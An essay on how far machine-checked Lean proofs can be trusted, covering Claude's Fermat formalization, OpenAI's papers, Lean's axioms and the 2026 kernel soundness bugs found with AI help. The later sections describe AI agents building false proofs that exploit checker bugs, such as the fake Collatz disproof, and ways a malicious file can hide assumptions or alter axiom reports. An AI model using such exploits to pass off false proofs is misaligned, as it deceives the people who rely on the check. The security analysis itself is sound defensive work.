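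Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel. Anthropic reports that at first they lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. The effort succeeded after the company switched to Prove2Me, a platform for dividing up formal proofs. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, credits the platform to its members Tianyi Peng and Shuze Chen, together with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Peng is also the Anthropic researcher who set up the attempt.

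Prove2Me works like a blueprint that contributors extend as they go. It keeps a graph of formal statements, and an agent (one copy of Claude) can work on any open statement. The platform compiles the agent's proof against only the statements it uses, just as `even_sum_three` above compiles while `even_plus_even` still has no proof. Other agents usually checked whether a new statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove it. The false lemma couldn't have made the final theorem false, but the agents could have wasted hours trying to prove it.

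A "Proved" mark on the platform meant only that each piece followed from the pieces below it. The team therefore rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as one Lean project and confirmed that the result used only Lean's three standard axioms and contained no `sorry`. The proof then passed comparator, a Lean tool that checks an untrusted solution against a theorem statement kept in a trusted file, and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

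Kevin Buzzard also checked the proof, on the 96-core machine Anthropic had lent him. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that even there it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. He ran comparator too, and it accepted the proof. Few volunteers could repeat these checks without help. But Anthropic says that in a small experiment, its researchers used three ordinary subscriptions to formalize another well-known result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days. People outside the big companies may soon be submitting proofs on that scale.

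Several people and projects share the credit for this proof. Anthropic says that Claude wrote it. The code includes 106 files adapted, with credit, from two human-written projects, one of them led by Buzzard. In his own post, Buzzard congratulates Anthropic and explains that Claude's argument covers only prime exponents from 17 up, so the smaller ones depend on an earlier human-written proof. The mathematical ideas belong to Andrew Wiles, Richard Taylor and the people they built on. Buzzard says that the formalization follows the early literature faithfully and adds nothing to it.

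Buzzard also says he was already 99.9% sure of the theorem, so the check added little to its credibility. He sees the achievement as evidence of what AI can now formalize. He still has work to do on his own project, because he promised his funders additions to Mathlib and a document that helps people explore the modern proof, and Anthropic's code provides neither.

### Why Mathlib reviews proofs that compile

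Anthropic's proof compiles, but Mathlib would not accept it as it stands. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its work with the human-written project and explain what might keep the proof out of the library. Anthropic published Claude's answer, which is quite harsh.

Some of the obstacles are style rules. Mathlib limits files to 1,500 lines, for example, and more than 900 of Claude's files are longer. The more serious problems affect what other people could do with the code. Contributors to a library build on each other's definitions, so a bad definition can spoil every later theorem that uses it, even if every proof is valid. This is why Mathlib's reviewers read definitions.

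Reviewers also ask whether a theorem is general enough. `IsEven` above applies only to natural numbers, so someone who needed the same fact about negative numbers would have to prove it again. Claude proved several famous theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general results. Mathlib's reviewers want the general statement, proved once. About two in five theorem statements in Claude's proof files repeat one from another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

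The third concern is upkeep. Lean and Mathlib keep changing, and a proof that compiles today may fail after an update. Lean's `simp` tactic, for instance, simplifies a goal with whatever suitable lemmas the library has at the time, so a new lemma can change the result and make the next step fail. The Equational Theories Project required contributors to list the lemmas explicitly in such places. When the Fermat project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of its proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair. An AI system can make such repairs, but the library's maintainers would have to rely on somebody to keep running it.

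Reviewers' time is also scarce. According to Claude's assessment, Mathlib's contribution page showed more than 2,600 open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision) as of mid-2026. On that page, Mathlib suggests that projects in a hurry set up their own repositories. It requires contributors to disclose their use of language models and tells them "it is essential that you understand all the content written by an AI".

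A kernel can check a proof without the rule that contributors must understand their code, but reviewers need someone who can explain why a definition has its form or how to generalize a lemma. The rule also keeps contributors from passing that work on to reviewers. But no program can test whether a contributor understands the code, so Mathlib's reviewers have to take a stranger's word for it, at least until they ask questions. Claude itself suggested that people use its files as a reference when rebuilding the useful parts for Mathlib, instead of copying the text.

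### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to the company, its models worked on each result for an average of three hours. Buzzard says in Xena that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and that OpenAI has since retracted three papers that had no Lean code, because of a sign error.

A kernel would reject a derivation that depended on a wrong sign, but those retractions are only weak evidence that papers with Lean code are more reliable. More than half of the 722 papers have no Lean code, so three picked at random would all lack it about one time in six. The three retracted papers also seem to share a single error, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

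Having some Lean code also doesn't guarantee that a paper's main result has been checked. In a separate count of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. He adds that nobody has yet done all the necessary checks on many of the other papers, although he has no reason to expect them to fail.

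Each paper names only "OpenAI" as its author. Benjamin Friedman calls this highly unusual in Proofs and Prompts, and thinks the company deliberately kept its mathematicians anonymous to show off its product. He is more troubled that people treated the problems as solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians could verify the solutions. For the papers with a full Lean proof, this objection would be much weaker once someone had read the statement and run the check. It still applies to the other papers, where readers must either study the argument or trust OpenAI.

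### Did credit separate from trust?

In the Busy Beaver project, machine checking replaced reputation as the reason to trust a proof. People accepted a proof from a contributor they knew only as mxdys, and mxdys still became an author. In other projects, reputation kept a role that the proof checker's kernel could not fill.

Before the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Commelin worried that mathematicians trusted Scholze so much that anyone who checked his proof would get no credit. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he could imagine spending two years on the proof, only for people to answer, "Wow, we already knew this, Peter proved it." He therefore asked Scholze to say publicly that the work mattered, and Scholze did so in a post on Buzzard's blog in December 2020. The check did not depend on Scholze's reputation, but Commelin needed that reputation to persuade other mathematicians that the check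 deserved recognition.

Reputation also affects which proofs people bother to check. In August 2026, Buzzard was at a music festival with poor reception when he noticed an email from someone he had never heard of, titled "End-to-end Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem". He assumed the sender was a crank. He learned that the email came from Anthropic only a week later, when he went through nearly 1,000 unread messages. Someone has to decide to run the kernel, which for a proof this size takes hours on a very large computer. An unknown person with the same 13 million lines might have waited much longer for an answer.

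Authorship has traditionally involved responsibility as well as credit. Bolan and colleagues point out that coauthors of a mathematics paper are supposed to answer jointly for its contents, a rule in the European Mathematical Society's code of practice. Fifty people who hardly know each other can't read everything the others have produced. When a kernel checks the proofs, they no longer have to vouch for each other's, but somebody still has to answer for the statements and for any programs that run outside the kernel.

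The AI companies have divided credit and responsibility in different ways. OpenAI put the company's name on its papers, so there is someone who can retract them. Anthropic refers to "Claude-authored results" and credits Claude with writing the Fermat proof, but the document that describes the proof has the company's name on it. Even when a model is credited as the author, a person or a company still has to answer for mistakes such as a wrong definition, because readers can't hold a model responsible.

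## What does a checked proof take for granted?

Every checked theorem depends on a logic and a list of axioms, and premise 3 is the assumption that these prove nothing false. An author can't change Lean's logic but can add an axiom with one line of code. A reader therefore needs to know whether Lean's foundations are sound, which is the same question for every proof, and whether this author has added any axioms.

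### The three standard axioms

Most mathematics in Lean uses three axioms in addition to the core logic. The chapter "Axioms and Computation" in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* gives their exact form.

The first is `propext`, short for "propositional extensionality". It makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. For example, "n is even" and "n + 2 is even" imply each other, so a proof may replace one with the other anywhere.

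`Quot.sound` is an axiom for treating different things as the same. For example, Lean can build a new type from the numbers and the relation of having the same remainder when divided by 7, and `Quot.sound` makes 4 and 11 the same element of that type. The axiom also implies that two functions are equal if they agree on every input, which the Busy Beaver proof in Rocq had to assume separately.

`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element, with no indication of how to find it. No program can do that, so Lean won't generate code for a definition that gets its data this way.

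Together, the three axioms imply the law of the excluded middle, that every proposition p is either true or false. To prove this, let U contain the proposition True, and let V contain the proposition False. If p holds, let both contain every other proposition as well. `Classical.choice` picks a member u of U and a member v of V. Either p holds, or u is True and v is False. In the second case, u and v differ. But if p were true, U and V would be the same collection, and `Classical.choice` would pick the same member from each. So p must be false.

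Constructive mathematicians object to `Classical.choice` because they think a proof that something exists should provide a way to find it. Most other mathematicians use all three principles without noticing.

### How Lean's logic compares with set theory

The usual foundation for mathematics is ZFC, the standard list of axioms for set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) describes two earlier results that connect ZFC to Lean. In 1997 Benjamin Werner built a version of set theory inside a logic like Lean's. In 2019 Mario Carneiro did the reverse, interpreting every Lean type as a set. In this model, a proposition becomes either the empty set or a set with one element, and a proof becomes that element. A false proposition such as 0 = 1 becomes the empty set, so it can't have a proof.

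Carneiro's model needs somewhat more than ZFC because it uses inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual constructions. The matching set theory is ZFC plus, for every number n, the assumption that at least n of these cardinals exist. Werner's and Carneiro's results show that the two systems are equiconsistent, meaning that if either contains a contradiction, so does the other.

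This is weaker than it sounds, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. Suppose ZFC is consistent. Then it can't prove its own consistency, so we could add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. The new theory is equiconsistent with ZFC but proves a false statement, so a proof in it isn't enough reason to believe a theorem.

Bresolin and Mamino rule out this problem for a large class of statements. They show that Lean's logic and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. If someone proved it in Lean, a mathematician who accepts ZFC and the inaccessible cardinals would have to accept the conjecture, because the extended set theory would also prove it.

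The class includes much of everyday mathematics, but not statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers. Bresolin and Mamino have checked part of their argument in Lean, but the direction a Lean user needs, from Lean to set theory, is proved on paper and relies on Carneiro's model. That model is also for a slightly older version of Lean's logic. Carneiro warned in 2024 that Lean 4 had added nested inductive types (such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees) and a new rule for structures, so the original soundness proof no longer applied directly. Other work covered some of the changes. He had also found an error in one of the original proof's technical lemmas, but it didn't affect the soundness result because the model can be built without that lemma.

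### Why a guarantee can't be unconditional

A proof within Lean's logic can't remove the last assumption, that the logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it contains basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Lean's logic meets both conditions, so it can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Such a proof would be worthless, because an inconsistent logic proves every statement.

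A stronger theory can prove that Lean's logic is consistent, but then someone has to trust the stronger theory. The same limit applies to con-leche, a kernel that now comes with Lean. A machine-checked proof shows that con-leche never accepts a proof of a contradiction, but that proof must assume something that can't be proved in the logic con-leche checks.

For some theorems, a reader needs to assume only that the logic is consistent. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be positive integers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n > 2, and Lean could confirm the equation by calculation. Lean would then prove both the theorem and its negation. So if Lean's logic is consistent, a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that the theorem is true. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) applies the same argument to software, where a program is safe if no input leads to a violation,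 since any violation would show up in a finite run.

The twin prime conjecture is different because, if it were false, no finite calculation could confirm that a pair of twin primes was the last. A reader of a Lean proof of the conjecture would therefore need a stronger guarantee than consistency, and Bresolin and Mamino's result provides one.

Ordinary mathematics papers also rely on axioms whose consistency nobody can prove without assuming something else, and they rarely list those axioms, so none of this is a weakness specific to Lean.

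### How to read an axiom report

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The four examples below show each command followed by the relevant part of Lean's output. They use `IsEven` and the theorem `even_sum_three` from the toy blueprint, in which the lemma `even_plus_even` still had no proof.

```lean
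theorem em_again (p : Prop) : p ∨ ¬p := Classical.em p
#print axioms em_again
-- [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]

#print axioms even_sum_three
-- [sorryAx]

axiom all_even (n : Nat) : IsEven n
theorem seven_even : IsEven 7 := all_even 7
#print axioms seven_even
-- [all_even]

theorem big_sum : (List.range 10001).sum = 50005000 := by
  native_decide
#print axioms big_sum
-- includes an axiom with "_native" in its name
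```

The first theorem is the law of the excluded middle. It is clean, because it depends only on the standard axioms.

The second depends on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, which can prove anything. The proof of `even_sum_three` has no gap of its own, so Lean's editor marks it as proved with a blue double check. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, that mark doesn't rule out gaps in the theorems a proof relies on, but the axiom list reveals them. Checking the list would also have caught the invalid proofs that a Lean user noticed in 2025 in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI prover. In the version of Lean that the prover used, a failed search could fill a gap with `sorry` without showing a warning.

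The third theorem is that 7 is even. Its proof is valid, but it relies on the false axiom `all_even`, which the author declared. Lean doesn't check whether new axioms are true or consistent, and no program could do so in general. An author could also use `all_even` to prove that 2 = 5. The proof of the last theorem uses compiled code to add the numbers from 0 to 10,000, and its extra axiom records the result.

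A theorem's list of axioms can change even if nobody edits its proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a check of the 26 Lean files on a small AI-written website. For one short theorem about remainders, Lean 4.35 listed `propext` and `Quot.sound`. Lean 4.36 also listed `Classical.choice`, because it found a different library proof of a fact the theorem needed. Eight of the site's theorems changed this way. The change was harmless unless someone had promised to avoid `Classical.choice`, as this site had. The check also found that the command `lake check` prints one combined list for a whole project, including Lean's own library. That list includes all three standard axioms even if the project's only theorem uses none, so a reader who wants to know which axioms a theorem uses has to query that theorem specifically.

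All of this assumes that the file isn't malicious. A malicious file can alter the list of axioms that Lean reports, so the axioms in a stranger's proof should be checked with a tool like comparator, which rejects any that the reader hasn't permitted.

### What compiled computation adds

The kernel can calculate, but only slowly. The tactic `native_decide` compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it and has the kernel accept the answer without checking it. Another tactic, `bv_decide`, gets a certificate from an outside solver and checks it with compiled Lean code. Anyone who accepts a proof that uses either tactic has to trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. They also have to trust that wherever a library replaces a definition with faster code, the code does the same thing.

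Suppose a library defines a test for even numbers and attaches a faster version that wrongly returns "true" for 7. `native_decide` would then assert that the test returns "true" for 7. The kernel, which uses the original definition, calculates "false". These results contradict each other, so anyone can combine them to prove any statement.

Such bugs have occurred in practice. In the discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), Niels Voss linked to several earlier threads where people had used `native_decide` to prove a contradiction. Voss also recalled that the AI company Harmonic had used the tactic in its proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, checked those uses by hand and concluded that they were fine. Checking by hand is reasonable for a few calculations, but it relies on a human reviewer in a process that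 was supposed to work without one.

Until version 4.28, Lean covered all these calculations with one general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which let the kernel call the compiler and accept its answer. A second axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, marked the proofs that did this. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that users were really trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", so the entry in a proof's list of axioms was useful only when it was absent. Even its absence was not always reliable, because a bug fixed in version 4.23 could leave `Lean.trustCompiler` off the list, according to Lean's release notes.

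Lean 4.29, released in March 2026, introduced a separate axiom for each native computation (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.29.0*, 2026). The tactic now runs the calculation first and then asserts the result. In an example from *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026), the axiom list for the theorem `bv_axiomCheck` used to include the two general axioms and now has `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` instead. A user can click on that name to jump to the tactic that added it. Version 4.35 removed the old machinery.

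A compiler bug can still produce a false axiom, so the trusted base is no smaller than before. But each axiom now states one result, which a reader could confirm with another program. Independent checkers couldn't handle the old proofs because they had no access to Lean's compiler, but now they can treat the computed result as an assumption and check the rest of the proof.

### Assuming a published result

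Authors sometimes have a good reason to declare an axiom. For example, a new proof may depend on a famous theorem that nobody has formalized yet, and formalizing it could take longer than the rest of the work. Rute thinks it can be acceptable to isolate an important earlier result as an axiom. The kernel then checks the new part, and the list of axioms shows exactly what that part depends on. An ordinary paper does much the same when it cites a theorem without proving it.

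But Rute also warns that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust". That is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, though it is easy to see why an axiom can do so much damage. Someone has to confirm that the published theorem is correct, which means relying on referees again. Someone also has to check that the axiom matches it. Take the familiar fact that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor, and suppose an author writes it like this:

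```lean
axiom exists_prime_factor (n : Nat) :
  ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ p ∣ n
```

Suppose an author adds the axiom that every positive integer has a prime divisor, forgetting the condition "greater than 1". No prime divides 1, so the axiom is false, and every theorem in the file could now follow from it. A forgotten condition in a theorem usually makes the proof fail, but the checker accepts an axiom without proof.

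An axiom can look true and still contradict the others. Lean's *Axioms* gives an example. Suppose f is a function that works on lists of any type, such as reversing a list. It seems that changing every item and then applying f should give the same result as applying f and then changing the items, as it does for reversing. But the standard axioms allow an f that returns an empty list if the items are natural numbers and leaves every other list alone. Take a list of one item that isn't a number, and a change that turns that item into 42. Changing the item first gives an empty list, while applying f first gives a list containing 42. Adding the plausible rule as an axiom would therefore let Lean prove a contradiction.

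Expert reviewers might spot such problems, but then the reader depends on those reviewers. People can check a stranger's proof that uses only the standard axioms by reading the statement and running the proof checker. If the proof adds three axioms, they also have to study those three claims, possibly from a field they don't know, before they can rely much on the result.

### Assumptions that no axiom report shows

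An author can avoid the axiom list entirely by making the assumption a hypothesis, a condition in the theorem itself. Lean even allows the condition to be somewhere else in the file:

```lean
variable (h : ∀ n, IsEven n)
include h

theorem seven_even_too : IsEven 7 := h 7
#print axioms seven_even_too
-- does not depend on any axioms
```

The two lines above the theorem add a hypothesis, so the full theorem is "if every number is even, then 7 is even". The theorem's own line shows only the conclusion, that 7 is even. The full theorem is true and needs no axioms. The command `#check seven_even_too` would display the whole statement, including the hypothesis. Rute mentions putting contradictory variables before a theorem as one of the simplest ways to make a worthless proof look convincing.

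A hypothesis can also contain a whole theory. *A direct proof of Infinity in NF-0* (2026) proves that a certain set theory must contain an infinite set. Its Lean version openly puts that theory's axioms into a structure called `PositiveModel`. The theorem takes such a structure as input, so the axiom audit lists only Lean's own axioms. Lean has checked that every model of the theory contains an infinite set. If the theory had no models, the theorem would still be true, but it would apply to nothing.

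A theorem is empty if nothing can satisfy its hypothesis, but an always-true condition inside a proof does no such harm, because any lemma that requires it also holds without it. People have confused the two in the dispute over the Riemann Hypothesis. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) audits Alpöge's Lean files after a manuscript by J. L. Nielsen called the proof invalid because of "vacuously true" objects in the formalization. The objection would matter if the final theorem had an impossible hypothesis or a wrong definition, but the Lean and Mathlib communities had already confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann Hypothesis.

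## How often do kernels accept false proofs?

Kernels have accepted false proofs many times. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI systems found seven bugs in about a month that could each make Lean's kernel accept a false theorem. Triggering any of the seven requires deliberately constructed input, so they matter much more for proofs from dishonest authors than for honest mistakes.

### Three kinds of failure

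A kernel will accept false proofs if the logic it implements is inconsistent. In 1971 the logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard soon showed that it proves a contradiction. A checker for that theory would accept false proofs even if its code had no bugs. Fixing this requires changing the logic, which can also invalidate proofs that don't exploit the flaw. Nobody has found such a flaw in Lean's logic, and the models that connect it to set theory make one unlikely.

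The logic can also be sound but the kernel's code wrong, so that the kernel accepts a step the logic forbids. Programmers can fix the code without changing the logic, and proofs written in good faith will normally pass the corrected kernel.

The kernel also depends on other software to run. A compiler turns its source code into machine instructions, a runtime manages its memory, and a library does its arithmetic on large numbers. An error in any of these can make a correctly written kernel give a wrong answer. Proofs that use `native_decide` depend on the compiler even more directly.

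### The record before 2026

In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described two definitions that Isabelle accepted even though together they lead to a contradiction. The first defines a type T whose only members are True and a proposition c. The second defines c as the claim that T has two different members. If c is true, the two members of T are the same, so c is false. If c is false, T has two different members, so c is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions at the time, but only later versions follow circles that pass through a type.

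Isabelle has had other soundness bugs as well. Paulson says that for all he knows someone will discover "a new and monstrous bug" tomorrow.

*Coq Coq Correct!*, a 2020 paper by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, reported that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq, which was then called Coq. They thought the theory behind the system was very reliable, and attributed the bugs to the difficulty of writing an efficient type checker whose code relies on many unstated assumptions. Some of these bugs allowed false proofs only in combination with an axiom. For example, in 2013 Daniel Schepler and Maxime Dénès found that Coq's test for whether a recursive function always finishes was too permissive. Combined with propositional extensionality (`propext` in Lean), this bug allowed a proof of a contradiction.

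Lean's early record is harder to interpret because the number of soundness bugs found each year depends on how hard people looked. Before 2026, most users were trying to prove theorems rather than break the kernel. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, an entry in a database of security flaws, covers one of the bugs from July 2026 and lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected, so the bug was present while contributors built Mathlib.

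### AI joins the search

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin, who started the Busy Beaver project, used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in several kernels. Stérin warned that the model had better hints for Rocq than for the other systems. A model with better hints should find more bugs in equally good code, so comparing the results can't show which kernel is safest.

A month later, an AI agent found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, a bug that lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) describes the bug and says that the "cost of discovering security bugs is collapsing."

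Patrick Hulin found the first of the summer's kernel bugs using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A definition must not mention an undeclared variable. Lean's kernel checked this for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for `opaque` definitions, whose contents later proofs can't unfold. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1, the patch of 22 July 2026, a malicious program could use the gap to get any theorem accepted. They add that the gap gives attackers little new ability, because the program has to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already has more direct methods. Comparator, which checks an exported copy of the proof separately, was not vulnerable.

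### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The problem is nearly a century old, and extensive testing has found no exception.

On 25 July 2026, three days after Hulin's bug was patched, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Kumar produced the proof with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust, accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the proof to a bug in Lean's kernel, reduced it to a short proof of `False` (Lean's standard false proposition), and reported it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*,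 says the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. They released the patched version, 4.32.2, the same day.

The missing check concerned nested inductive types, such as the tree whose branches form a list of trees:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node (branches : List Tree)
```

To deal with `List Tree`, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, a private copy of the list type specialized to trees, and checks that copy. This works for lists, but some types take an extra argument, known as a phantom parameter, that their contents never mention. The auxiliary type left such arguments out, so the kernel never checked them and could accept an argument of the wrong type. Because the kernel checks proofs by checking types, one unchecked expression was enough to make it accept a proof of any statement.

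Someone who types the same declaration into a Lean file gets an error, because the elaborator does check the argument. Kumar's proof bypassed the elaborator by metaprogramming, which means writing a Lean program that builds definitions and passes them directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming to block the attack, but de Moura calls this misguided. An attacker can also write Lean's compiled files by hand or alter the computer's memory, and the elaborator was never supposed to be trusted, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations by itself. He also stresses that the bug was in the implementation, not in Lean's logic.

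Nanoda accepted the proof because of a different bug. It did check the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but it mishandled projections, the expressions that pick one field out of a structure. A projection records the name of the structure's type, and nanoda didn't verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda's fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, but the Collatz proof was checked with a version that predated the fix. The skipped argument was built so that this older version would accept it. According to Lean's release notes for 4.32.2, the exploit worked even against Comparator, and anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs should update nanoda too.

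Oddly, the proof combined two unrelated bugs within days of the second one being fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggests that models had only just become strong enough to find this kind of bug, which would explain why several people found one in the same month.

Kumar had a reason to publish a spectacular example. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) says that he used it in the launch of a company built on Candle, a proof checker that he helped to write and that has its own machine-checked proof of correctness. The post also says that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. VulnCheck rates the bug's severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10. De Moura said "This is going to keep happening," according to the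 bug report on the mailing list of Openwall (2026), a project that distributes security notices.

### The August bug hunt

Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. By 1 August they had found and fixed six more programming mistakes. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (10 August 2026) classify three as soundness bugs, one as possibly a soundness bug, and two as having no known effect on soundness. Nanoda caught all six.

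Selsam then reported two further kernel bugs and one in the runtime, found with OpenAI's internal models. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (21 August 2026) describe the repairs, and de Moura published a second postmortem, on the whole hunt, three days later. Together with Hulin's bug and Kumar's, this makes seven confirmed soundness bugs in the kernel between 22 July and 21 August, counting each under the release that fixed it:

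| What the kernel got wrong | Found by | Fixed in | Does the false proof survive export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed stray variables in `opaque` definitions | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.32.1 | No |
| Skipped phantom arguments in nested types | Kumar, with AI assistance | 4.32.2 | Yes |
| Mishandled Lean's module system | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | 4.33.0 | No |
| Failed to recognize some types as propositions | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | 4.33.0 | Yes |
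| Allowed names that clash with the kernel's own | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | 4.33.0 | No |
| Gave answers that depended on earlier comparisons | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | 4.33.1 | Yes |
| Treated a type it couldn't simplify as "not a proposition" | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | 4.33.1 | Yes |

The last column matters because careful users check an inert export of a stranger's proof, as people did for the Riemann Hypothesis. An attacker can't use three of the seven bugs against these users, because those bugs require a malicious program running alongside the kernel. An attacker can exploit the other four through the exported proof itself.

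The bug about earlier comparisons came from an attempt to save time. A kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal. When Lean's test finds that they are, the result is reliable, but it sometimes misses equalities that a better test would find. The kernel stored the matches it found and combined them, so if A had matched B and B had matched C, it treated A and C as matching even where the direct test would have failed. The result for A and C then depended on which expressions the kernel had compared before.

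Although A and C really were equivalent, this caused a problem when the kernel generated the induction rule for a new type. It does so in two passes, one for the rule's type and one for how the rule computes. With a carefully chosen definition, the same comparison could succeed in one pass and fail in the other, so the two halves of the rule did not match. An OpenAI agent used this to build two different false proofs. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, part of a public collection of tests for kernels, reports that versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 of the official kernel all accept its false proof. The repaired kernel rejects it, as do nanoda and lean4lean, Carneiro's kernel written in Lean.

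The other bug in 4.33.1 let some terms bypass the kernel's ban on taking data out of a proof. Lean needs this ban because it treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so a proof of "some number is less than 2" built from 0 counts as the same proof as one built from 1. If a program could get the number back out, equal proofs would give 0 and 1, and Lean would prove that 0 = 1. To enforce the ban, the kernel must first determine whether a term is a proof. In some cases it couldn't simplify the relevant type far enough to tell, and it treated the term as not being a proof instead of stopping with an error, so the ban didn't apply.

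Nanoda also accepted the false proof based on this bug. It is the only one of the seven known to have passed both the official kernel and a then up-to-date version of nanoda. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have the bug.

### Errors outside the kernel

The third bug Selsam found in the second batch was in Lean's runtime. The runtime counts how many places use each object in memory, so that it can reuse the space when the count falls to zero. The counter had 32 bits. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could overflow it, make the kernel read memory that the runtime had already released, and use this to prove `False`. The attack didn't require any error in the kernel's own rules. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected.

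The same release addressed bugs in GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean give incorrect results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. GMP isn't part of the kernel's code, but the kernel uses it to calculate with large numbers.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which shows a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem, with Lean's blue check marks beside them. The apparent proof relies on a bug the company had found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

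The bug is in a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at a position far beyond the end, the function's definition in Lean's logic gives the empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. As in the earlier example of a faulty test for even numbers, `native_decide` then contradicts ordinary evaluation. It proves that the empty text equals the phrase "a truly marvelous proof", and Fermat's theorem follows from the contradiction.

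Trail of Bits says this is not a kernel bug. The kernel behaved as `native_decide` requires, and the list of axioms for the fake theorem includes one with `_native` in its name, so a reader who permits only the three standard axioms would reject the proof without knowing about the bug. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report. They took five days to fix the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code, which was present in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

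### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

In Xena, Kevin Buzzard accepts neither some people's view that a paper with Lean code must be correct nor others' view that soundness bugs, together with AI systems that exploit them, make a Lean check nearly worthless. The record supports him, but how often kernels accept false proofs depends a good deal on where the proofs come from.

An honest author's mistake gets past the kernel only if it triggers a bug, which is very unlikely with the bugs of 2026. Those in the table require a program that interacts with the kernel directly or input designed around the flaw. If someone writing ordinary Lean code gets a step wrong, the elaborator will usually report the error first. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 (14 September 2026), Selsam's last three bugs matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for a project that only compiles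 its own code.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche, the kernel with a machine-checked consistency proof, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. So no theorem in Mathlib was accepted only because of a bug in the official kernel, unless the compiler or runtime behind con-leche also made an error. If Mathlib's nearly 300,000 theorems were independent trials, finding no failures would imply a failure rate below about 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. They are far from independent, since they build on each other and share a style, so that figure is only a rough guide. Still, an honest author is probably much more likely to have written the wrong statement than to have triggered a kernel bug by accident.

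None of this applies to someone looking for a bug, because that person chooses the input. By 1 August 2026, three separate searches with AI help had each found a way to make Lean's official kernel accept a false theorem. Anyone with a strong model and a few weeks that summer would have had a fair chance of finding such a bug and keeping it secret. The known bugs have been fixed, but Lean's developers are still rewriting parts of the kernel, and the models used to find bugs are improving. This weakens the claim that a checked proof deserves the same confidence whoever wrote it, because a pass from one kernel is weaker evidence when the author may have been looking for a bug than when the author only wanted to prove the theorem.

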